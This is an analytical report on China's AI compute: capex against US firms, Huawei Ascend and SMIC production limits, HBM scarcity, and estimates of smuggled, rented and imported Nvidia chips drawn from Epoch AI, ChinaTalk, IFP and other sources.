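Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and counts as about half an H100 equivalent (H100e), a unit based on eight-bit operations, so its compute costs about $40,000 per H100e. Chinese buyers pay only about $27,000 per H100e for the H200, so they have reason to want it even though it is an old design.

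In practice the difference is probably wider than these prices suggest, because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of its chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve as more Chinese developers use it and report problems, but is still years behind Nvidia's.

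Suppose American and Chinese companies spend the same share of capex on chips, and the American companies buy only B300s while the Chinese companies buy only 950DTs. A spending ratio of 5.6 to 1 would then become 19 to 1 in new arithmetic power, and 7.5 to 1 would become 25 to 1. The ratios in new memory bandwidth would stay at 5.6 to 1 and 7.5 to 1. These results assume that Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they could pay for.

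### Whether money or chips limits China

The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost $30 billion at $20,000 each. That is 30 per cent of Goldman's capex total for the four Chinese companies and 21 per cent of Moody's larger total.

Much of a capex budget is spent on things other than processors, so a stricter test compares the cost of the chips with the processor budget alone. If every company followed ByteDance's first plan and spent 53 per cent of its capex on processors, that budget would be $53 billion on Goldman's total and $74 billion on Moody's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made AI compute at about 80 per cent. If other Chinese chips give the same value for money, buying all of China's production would cost about $37 billion. That would leave between $16 billion and $37 billion, with no more Chinese-made chips to buy.

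On these assumptions, chip supply limits China's large technology companies more than money does. Ascend-class chips would have to cost about $28,000 each on Goldman's total, or $40,000 on Moody's, before domestic chips used up the processor budget.

Chinese companies' statements and purchases also suggest that the supply of chips and servers limits their spending. People familiar with ByteDance's plan told the Financial Times that the company could raise its budget significantly if it had access to more advanced chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2025 that even the fastest possible supply and installation of servers couldn't meet demand, according to GMT8 Press. Tencent's large prepayments may also reflect worry about supply, although they could simply be a condition of a big order.

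A larger Chinese budget may buy few extra chips because hardware prices are rising. GMT8 Press links ByteDance's 25 per cent budget increase, from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan, to higher hardware costs. NextFin News reports that memory prices have surged and that Nvidia's prices have risen by more than 15 per cent. If prices rose by a quarter, ByteDance's 200 billion yuan would buy the same number of processors as it had planned to buy for 160 billion.

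The comparison leaves out several costs and sources of supply:

- An AI chip needs a server, cooling and networking, which a price of $20,000 doesn't cover. If these come out of the processor budget and add half to the price, each chip costs $30,000, and money becomes the limit on Goldman's total but not on Moody's.
- Chinese companies can spend the remainder on imported chips or on sites abroad. At $27,000 each, $16 billion to $37 billion would pay for between 600,000 and 1.4 million H200s, if both governments allowed the sales.
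- Other buyers, such as state telecoms companies, take some of the Ascend chips. The large technology companies then have even fewer to buy.
- Companies may spend money in 2026 on chips for 2027, so one year's budget doesn't match one year's production.

Spending also varies widely between companies within the national total. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The gap between the two countries is much wider in start-up funding than in capex. Stanford University's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups.

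A shortage of money can limit DeepSeek while a shortage of chips limits ByteDance. The two are connected because developers that rent compute pay more when chips are scarce. More domestic chips would help DeepSeek by lowering its rental costs, but it would still need to raise far more money to do as much training as its American competitors.

If the United States let large Chinese companies buy chips freely, their budgets would start to matter. If they paid American prices for the same chips and kept their present budgets, the ratio of new American to Chinese compute would fall to roughly the spending ratio, between 5 and 8 to 1. To reduce it to 2 to 1 against Moody's American total, they would need about $390 billion of capex in a year, nearly three times what Moody's expects them to spend.

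Chinese cloud companies would struggle to fund that much spending. Alibaba's net profit fell 75 per cent in the quarter when its capex jumped, and it then raised about $10 billion by selling shares. Tencent's free cash flow turned negative for the first time. Goldman notes that Chinese hyperscalers earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, where fierce competition keeps AI prices low, while American cloud companies sell worldwide. Morgan Stanley estimates the return on AI investment at 13 to 20 per cent for Chinese cloud companies and 25 to 50 per cent for North American ones. State money could cover some of the difference, but Lee warns that it can't guarantee paying customers, and data centres without them may sit partly idle.

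## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If Huawei keeps its 80 per cent share of Chinese-made compute, all Chinese makers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e.

### Processor dies, memory and packaging

SMIC makes the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips on N+3, the third version of its 7-nanometre process. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's older N6 process but falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips is about twice as dense.

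Many of SMIC's dies don't work. Yield, the share of usable dies on a wafer, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. With the same density of defects, the yield for an 800 mm² die would be only 12 per cent. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the two dies in each of its chips from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent (arithmetic). The smaller dies also help explain why the newer chip has less computing power.

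Estimates of SMIC's actual yield are in this range. CNAS put its 7-nanometre yield at 26 per cent in September 2026, against 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Live Trading News' *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Morgan Stanley had expected about 30 per cent for AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The two figures may refer to different dies, but they don't suggest rapid improvement. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips. That now looks too strong if Huawei is making as many 950s as Epoch AI estimates, though each working chip uses a lot of wafer.

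By a rough calculation, Huawei would need about 10,000 wafers a month to reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips, or fewer if it still has dies that TSMC made. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a standard wafer. If 26 per cent of them work, each chip uses two, and one chip in five is lost in packaging, a wafer gives about 15 finished 950s. The same method gives about eight 910Cs.

Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can process differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which it considered conservative (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put China's whole output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. Even the lower figure would probably cover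 Huawei's AI chips, but it would leave little for phone processors and other companies' chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. China's main supplier is CXMT, and a smaller company, XMC, is also starting production. A December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. High yields are difficult because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers had an 82 per cent chance of being good, only a fifth of the stacks would work.

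Packaging doesn't seem to limit production yet. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and US export controls don't cover many of the tools they need. But Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. It aims to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, while SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. That would use more wafer area per chip and make each packaging failure more expensive.

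### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source, then how many chips that memory will support. The table adds each group's computing power, calculated at about 0.5 H100e per 950 and 0.8 per 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
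| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | About 880,000 |

Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM, and they provide about 14 per cent of the computing power. The 910Cs provide about 40 per cent, but Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, which would prevent Huawei from repeating that in 2027. Much of the stockpile came from Samsung, which shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between when the US announced its HBM restrictions and when they took effect, according to Patel and colleagues.

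The 950PR's slower memory makes it less suitable for generating answers, so measuring the chip only by its arithmetic performance overstates how useful Huawei's output is for some work.

One weak input is the amount of smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI infers from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. The timing of CXMT's production matters more. The model assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters. Without them, Huawei's total would be about 1.2 million H100e, or just over 5 per cent of Nvidia's (arithmetic).

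Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei is just under 4 per cent, and even the extremes of its range are no higher than 6 per cent. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has far less computing power. The total for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, although a company's shipping target is weak confirmation.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

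For later years, Epoch AI's main projection includes only chips with Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will expand HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the projection, Huawei's share of that output falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

| Case | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
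|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 (arithmetic) | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, with very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Across Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei remains more than 20 times behind Nvidia in the projections that use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The smuggling case tests how much difference extra memory could make, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, about two-fifths of what Goldman Sachs expects four large Chinese companies to invest in 2026.

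The 2030 case is also optimistic. It assumes that China can process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above one published estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei doubles the performance of its chips with every generation. Nvidia's production is held at its 2028 level, which favours Huawei in the comparison.

Even with more memory, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to fall to 11 times in HBM but rise to 9 times in compute per gigabyte. Nvidia's overall advantage in compute would therefore only halve, from about 200 times to 100 times. The forecast for compute per gigabyte is uncertain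 because Nvidia hasn't decided how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have.

Huawei does better in total memory bandwidth, where its output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

The projection probably understates what China can make without foreign memory, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. If Huawei built a successor twice as powerful and made 750,000 a year, those chips would add roughly 760,000 H100e in 2028 and bring the total to about 1.7 million (arithmetic), which is under 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans don't include such a chip, but the company could add one if HBM stays scarce.

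Huawei's production might even fall in 2027, because it will no longer have the stockpile it uses to make most of its 910Cs and CXMT will still be expanding. A forecast that extrapolates from the near-doubling of Huawei's chip production between 2025 and 2026 would miss this possible drop.

CXMT's low yield adds to the risk. It matters little for 2026, because Huawei would lose only about 14 per cent of its computing power if CXMT and XMC delivered no usable HBM. But by 2028, most of Huawei's production could depend on that yield. Live Trading News also reports that CXMT has started making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer generation, so its technology is advancing even though it can't yet produce HBM reliably in volume.

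### Huawei's earlier date for the Ascend 960DT

In September 2026 Huawei said that the Ascend 960DT, a version of the Ascend 960 chip for training models, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. That is three quarters earlier than in the roadmap that TrendForce (2025) reported.

McGuire's date of 2028 for a widely available Chinese chip stronger than the H200 assumes Huawei's original release schedule. If Huawei meets the new date and can make the chip in volume, China could have such a chip in 2027. But releasing the chip earlier doesn't give Huawei any more HBM. If the 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT and needs twice the memory, Huawei gets the same total compute from the same supply of memory, with half as many chips. It would get more total compute if the 960DT delivered more compute per gigabyte than the 950DT.

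The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as the roadmap had promised, which is some reason to take the date seriously. But Huawei has not shown that it can make the 960DT in large numbers, and SMIC will make the 960DT's dies on the same N+3 process as the 950's.

### How two earlier forecasts have done

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that by the end of the year, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's production more than SMIC's output would. The table shows that forecast alongside McGuire's two estimates from December 2025. He set the higher one above nearly all public estimates.

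| Huawei's production of Ascend chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | No figure |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | No figure |

SemiAnalysis was right about the importance of HBM. It calculated that SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that CXMT could supply memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to that range, but the two are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its estimates of CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis. They also differ more in HBM stacks than in chips. Epoch AI's chips are 950DTs, which need four stacks each, half as many as a 910C. They would use about 1 million stacks in total, whereas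 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million.

SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's total for two reasons. It expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei still had enough for several hundred thousand chips. It also considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei later used it in half its chips. If Epoch AI's figures are right, Huawei will make 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026.

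The forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity has held for Huawei but perhaps not for its competitors. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that a shortage of wafers is a more immediate problem for Chinese chip companies than design. Tom's Hardware reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and couldn't meet demand. But that figure covers all of SMIC's factories, and SMIC's co-chief executive said most of the surge in demand was for products other than processors, such as power-management chips.

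McGuire's high case turned out less extreme than he intended. Its production figure for 2025 matches what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think Huawei made, even though it was twice the figure in his median case and four times the US government's estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between his median and high cases.

McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia, has held up better. Even in his high case, Huawei's output falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would increase its production by half each year and move quickly to more powerful chips, so Huawei would fall behind even while doubling its own production. Epoch AI also gets about 4 per cent for 2026, though it expects both companies to make fewer chips than McGuire did. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, compared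 with his 6.75 million.

The 2027 figure of 4 million Huawei chips is now the least likely part of the high case. McGuire based it on a general assumption of growth and didn't calculate how much HBM the chips would need. If the foreign stockpile runs out in 2026, Huawei would have to find memory for more than twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026.

### Why China could supply 90 per cent of its own AI chips

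The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Their share also rises when foreign chips leave the Chinese market, so it could grow this much even if China's chip shortage continues.

For example, suppose Chinese factories supply 1 million H100e in a year and China imports 1.5 million. The domestic share is 40 per cent. If imports fell to about 110,000 and domestic production stayed the same, the share would rise to 90 per cent.

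Both governments are pushing Chinese companies to buy a larger share of their AI chips from domestic makers. The United States restricts what Nvidia can sell to China, while Beijing has in effect blocked the H200 and told data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026, firms planned to spend 46 per cent of their AI-chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30 per cent.

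Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028. If other Chinese companies used the rest of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory equally well, China would make about 1.5 million in total (this report's calculation). That could be 90 per cent of the chips China obtained that year, but only about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Goldman Sachs compares Chinese production with what China needs, and gets a much lower figure. According to Caixin Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge 46% annually through 2035, Goldman says* (2026), China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres or below fell 92 per cent short of demand in 2025, and Goldman expects the shortfall to narrow to 34 per cent by 2035. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* says Goldman expects demand to grow 17 per cent a year. If supply and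 demand both grew steadily, these forecasts imply that China would meet about 15 per cent of its demand in 2028 and just under a quarter in 2030. The figures include wafers for phones and other products, so they can't be compared directly with UBS's forecast, but they are a better guide to whether China has enough chips.

### Chinese makers other than Huawei

Cambricon is one of Huawei's strongest Chinese competitors. Its revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million). Moore Threads' revenue grew faster from a smaller base, to 1.74 billion yuan. Alibaba plans to increasingly train its Qwen models on processors from its chip subsidiary, T-Head.

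These companies may account for more of China's output than Epoch AI estimates. Huawei had a fifth of China's AI-processor market in 2025, according to an estimate from the Chinese broker Everbright Securities cited by the Hindustan Times. UBS thinks Chinese companies together had 40 per cent, which would mean Huawei made only half of the Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's figure of 80 per cent for Huawei refers to computing power, and the market shares may refer to sales, so both could be right. But if Huawei provided only half of Chinese-made compute, the national total for 2026 would be about 1.8 million H100e instead of 1.1 million. Even that would be less than 8 per cent of Nvidia's output.

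Having more chip designers doesn't necessarily increase the number of AI chips China can make. When the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limit, a stack that goes into a Cambricon chip is one that Huawei can't use. Competition would raise China's total output only if other designers got more computing power from the same memory or made useful chips without HBM.

More factories would increase the supply of wafers. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chip manufacturer, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production and plans to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building factories, which together could produce more than SMIC by 2026, according to reports cited by Patel and colleagues in 2025. But in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese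 company mass-producing chips of this class.

Beijing reportedly wants 100,000 wafers of 7- and 5-nanometre capacity within one or two years, and another 500,000 by 2030. Morgan Stanley forecast far less, at most 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips at SMIC by 2027. At a 26 per cent yield, that works out to enough for about 3 million Ascend 950s a year. Under that forecast, Huawei could double its production if it had enough memory.

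### What extreme ultraviolet lithography would change

SMIC prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explain that EUV can print more difficult patterns in fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for error. With EUV machines, SMIC could put more transistors on each die and probably get more working dies from each wafer. Epoch AI expects that without them, TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

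An EUV breakthrough would therefore help most with the weakness of each Chinese chip, a problem that Epoch AI expects to become more important after 2028. If Huawei's chips in the optimistic 2030 case were twice as dense and got twice as much compute from each gigabyte of memory, its output would rise to between 24 and 36 million H100e, still no more than about a third of Nvidia's output in 2028 (arithmetic).

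China is unlikely to be making chips with its own advanced lithography machines by 2030. Epoch AI expects such machines only after that year, and Graylin and colleagues quote Chinese contacts who pointed to about 2031. Even with a working machine, SMIC would need many more of them and time to develop a reliable process.

China is still trying to replace foreign DUV machines. It has reportedly begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, which use a layer of water beneath the lens to focus light more finely (Kwang and Lee). There is reason for caution, because no factory has ever used the 28-nanometre immersion machine that the Chinese company SMEE announced in 2023, according to Live Trading News. Goldman Sachs has put domestic lithography at only 65 nanometres, about 20 years behind the West (Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs*). If the new machines work well, they would protect SMIC's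 expansion from tighter export controls years before they helped it make denser chips.

Huawei's other plan, in case EUV doesn't arrive, is LogicFolding, a technique that stacks two processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports a 54 per cent gain in density on a 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and run hotter. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack dies made on a much denser process in 2028.

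## How much foreign compute China can import, smuggle or rent

Chinese factories supply less than half of the compute that Chinese developers use. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up every source of this compute it could find and got 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If all the rented chips are American designs, American-designed chips provide 68 per cent of that total (calculated from ChinaTalk's figures).

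| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A forecast based on domestic output leaves out everything below the first row. One based on Chinese capex includes legal imports but misses most of the smuggled and rented chips, which are just over half the total and the hardest part to estimate.

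### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling at two points, when chips leave legitimate sellers and when traders sell them inside China. Every smuggled chip passes through both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The first estimate starts from alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers, or 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

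Epoch AI then adjusts the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and authorities detect about 25 per cent of diverted compute, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are around that level. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the estimate most, because the known cases are divided by it. A rate of 10 per cent would make the estimate two and a half times as high.

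The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. Sales per vendor are much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through these vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The estimate's median is 700,000 H100e.

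Averaging the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is narrower than either original range, partly because averaging narrows it. The two estimates share several cases, so their errors are probably related and the true uncertainty may be wider.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mostly because it assumes a different mix of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 per cent more computing power, because it estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The two estimates only weakly support each other, since both build on the same CNAS estimate for 2024. A single case can also change them considerably. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro allegations became public.

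Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e (our calculation). This estimate covers only servers that came through Malaysia and were declared in China, so a national total of several hundred thousand H100e is plausible. However, two countries' trade statistics rarely match exactly, and some of the difference may be unrelated to AI chips.

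Smuggling continued in 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that likely reached China. Some went to universities and others passed through Southeast Asia. The report also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips, the same amount Epoch AI gives for Megaspeed.

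### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia that it couldn't legally buy. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service and did not count as exporting the chip, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

ChinaTalk estimated how much foreign compute Chinese firms rent by starting with known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres elsewhere, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported projects. The known projects give a minimum, but the multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would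 say.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from a ceiling of about 20 million H100e, the amount sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what cloud companies have set aside for American frontier developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million is 11 per cent of that ceiling, and the top of its range is 20 per cent. The ceiling is too high to narrow the estimate much, because it includes capacity rented by companies all over the world. It does show that the rental market was large enough for Chinese use to grow several times over.

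In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training, and suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader is right about the delay. Chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same cluster, so the engineers' distance from them matters little.

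ChinaTalk's view had changed by November. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It argues that rented chips are especially valuable for training because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. As further evidence, it cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

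### Legal imports and the H200

Most of the 460,000 H100e that China imported legally came from Nvidia chips designed to comply with the export controls of the time. The H20 contributed about 224,000 H100e, the H800 116,000 and the A800 38,000. The H20 total represents almost 1.5 million chips, though measuring them in H100e understates how useful they are for serving models.

China's legal supply of imported compute largely stopped when the US government halted H20 sales in April 2025. H200 sales could have restored it. One million H200s, roughly the most the January 2026 rule would permit, would have tripled China's legally imported compute.

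Far fewer H200s than that arrived. ChinaTalk left Chinese companies' H200 orders out of its April total because regulators had not cleared them, and the head of BIS told Congress in July that there had been very few shipments. The Hindustan Times reported that by December Beijing had effectively blocked the H200 to make companies buy Chinese chips.

The same article reports that many H200s are thought to be in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them into the mainland gradually. This is hard to reconcile with the July testimony. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so a seller needs a licence to ship an H200 there too. Either the stockpile arrived after July or without licences, or it is smaller than rumoured. If it exists, it is the only source from which China could quickly get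 more American chips without a new decision in Washington.

### A forecast that counted on the H200

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that about 60 per cent of the compute China acquired in 2026 would be legally imported H200s and 25 per cent would be Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad for Huawei through other companies.

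His total was 320,000 B300 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Each B300, a Blackwell chip, equals about 2.5 H100e, so his total is about 800,000 H100e. The table compares his forecast with later estimates. The smuggling figure is very rough because it is the difference between a 2026 total implied by the Institute for Progress (IFP) and Epoch AI's total for 2025.

| New compute in 2026 (H100e) | Grunewald's forecast | Later estimates |
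|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | Very few |
| Ascend chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | About 260,000, smuggled chips only |
| Total | 800,000 | About 1.1 million |

The total was within his forecast range only because two large errors offset each other. He expected far too many Nvidia H200s and less than a quarter of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make.

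His H200 estimate was wrong because he assumed that American approval and Chinese demand would be enough for China to import the chips. Chinese companies did want them, but Beijing had its own reason to refuse them, and his range didn't fully allow for this. Without the H200s, and with the other sources at his central estimates, the total is 320,000 H100e, below his lower bound of 375,000.

He was right that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei. But Huawei still had foreign HBM, and it put slower memory in half its chips. Correcting only the H200 figure would have made the forecast of total compute less accurate.

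Grunewald excluded rented chips because he was forecasting what China would own. But he mentioned that the largest cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance might reach 250,000 B300 equivalents by the summer, which would be almost four-fifths of the compute he expected China to acquire during the year. Even a reasonable forecast of what China will own can therefore be a poor guide to what Chinese developers can train.

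### Why estimates of China's total differ

IFP estimated 4.6 million H100e for 2026, according to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. IFP expected this to grow to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent from American-designed chips.

The 2026 figure is 1.8 million higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because it is a later count. IFP attributes nearly a quarter of the total to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times. The rows below combine those shares with the ServerNews figures. The 2027 split assumes that every chip not designed in America is Chinese.

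| H100e | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, 2026 | IFP forecast, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 2.9 million, with legal imports |
| Chinese-designed and legally imported | 1.4 million | 2.7 million | 3.1 million, Chinese-designed only |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The two organisations agree on rented compute. Most of the difference is in the third row, where IFP's figure is 1.3 million H100e higher. Chinese chipmakers' output in 2026, about 1.1 million H100e by Epoch AI's figures, would account for nearly all of that difference. The gap in smuggling would roughly fit if IFP used an estimate close to Epoch AI's and added some chips for 2026.

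ChinaTalk's newer model seems to give an even higher total. It puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November, down from more than a third in April. If 1.2 million H100e is about a fifth, the total is around 6 million. The amount rented hardly changed between the two estimates. Its share fell because the count of chips inside China was much higher.

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino also checked its April total of about 2.8 million H100e by estimating how much compute China would need for the models it trains and serves. He got about the same number. ChinaTalk calls this method less precise than counting chips, so the close match may be luck.

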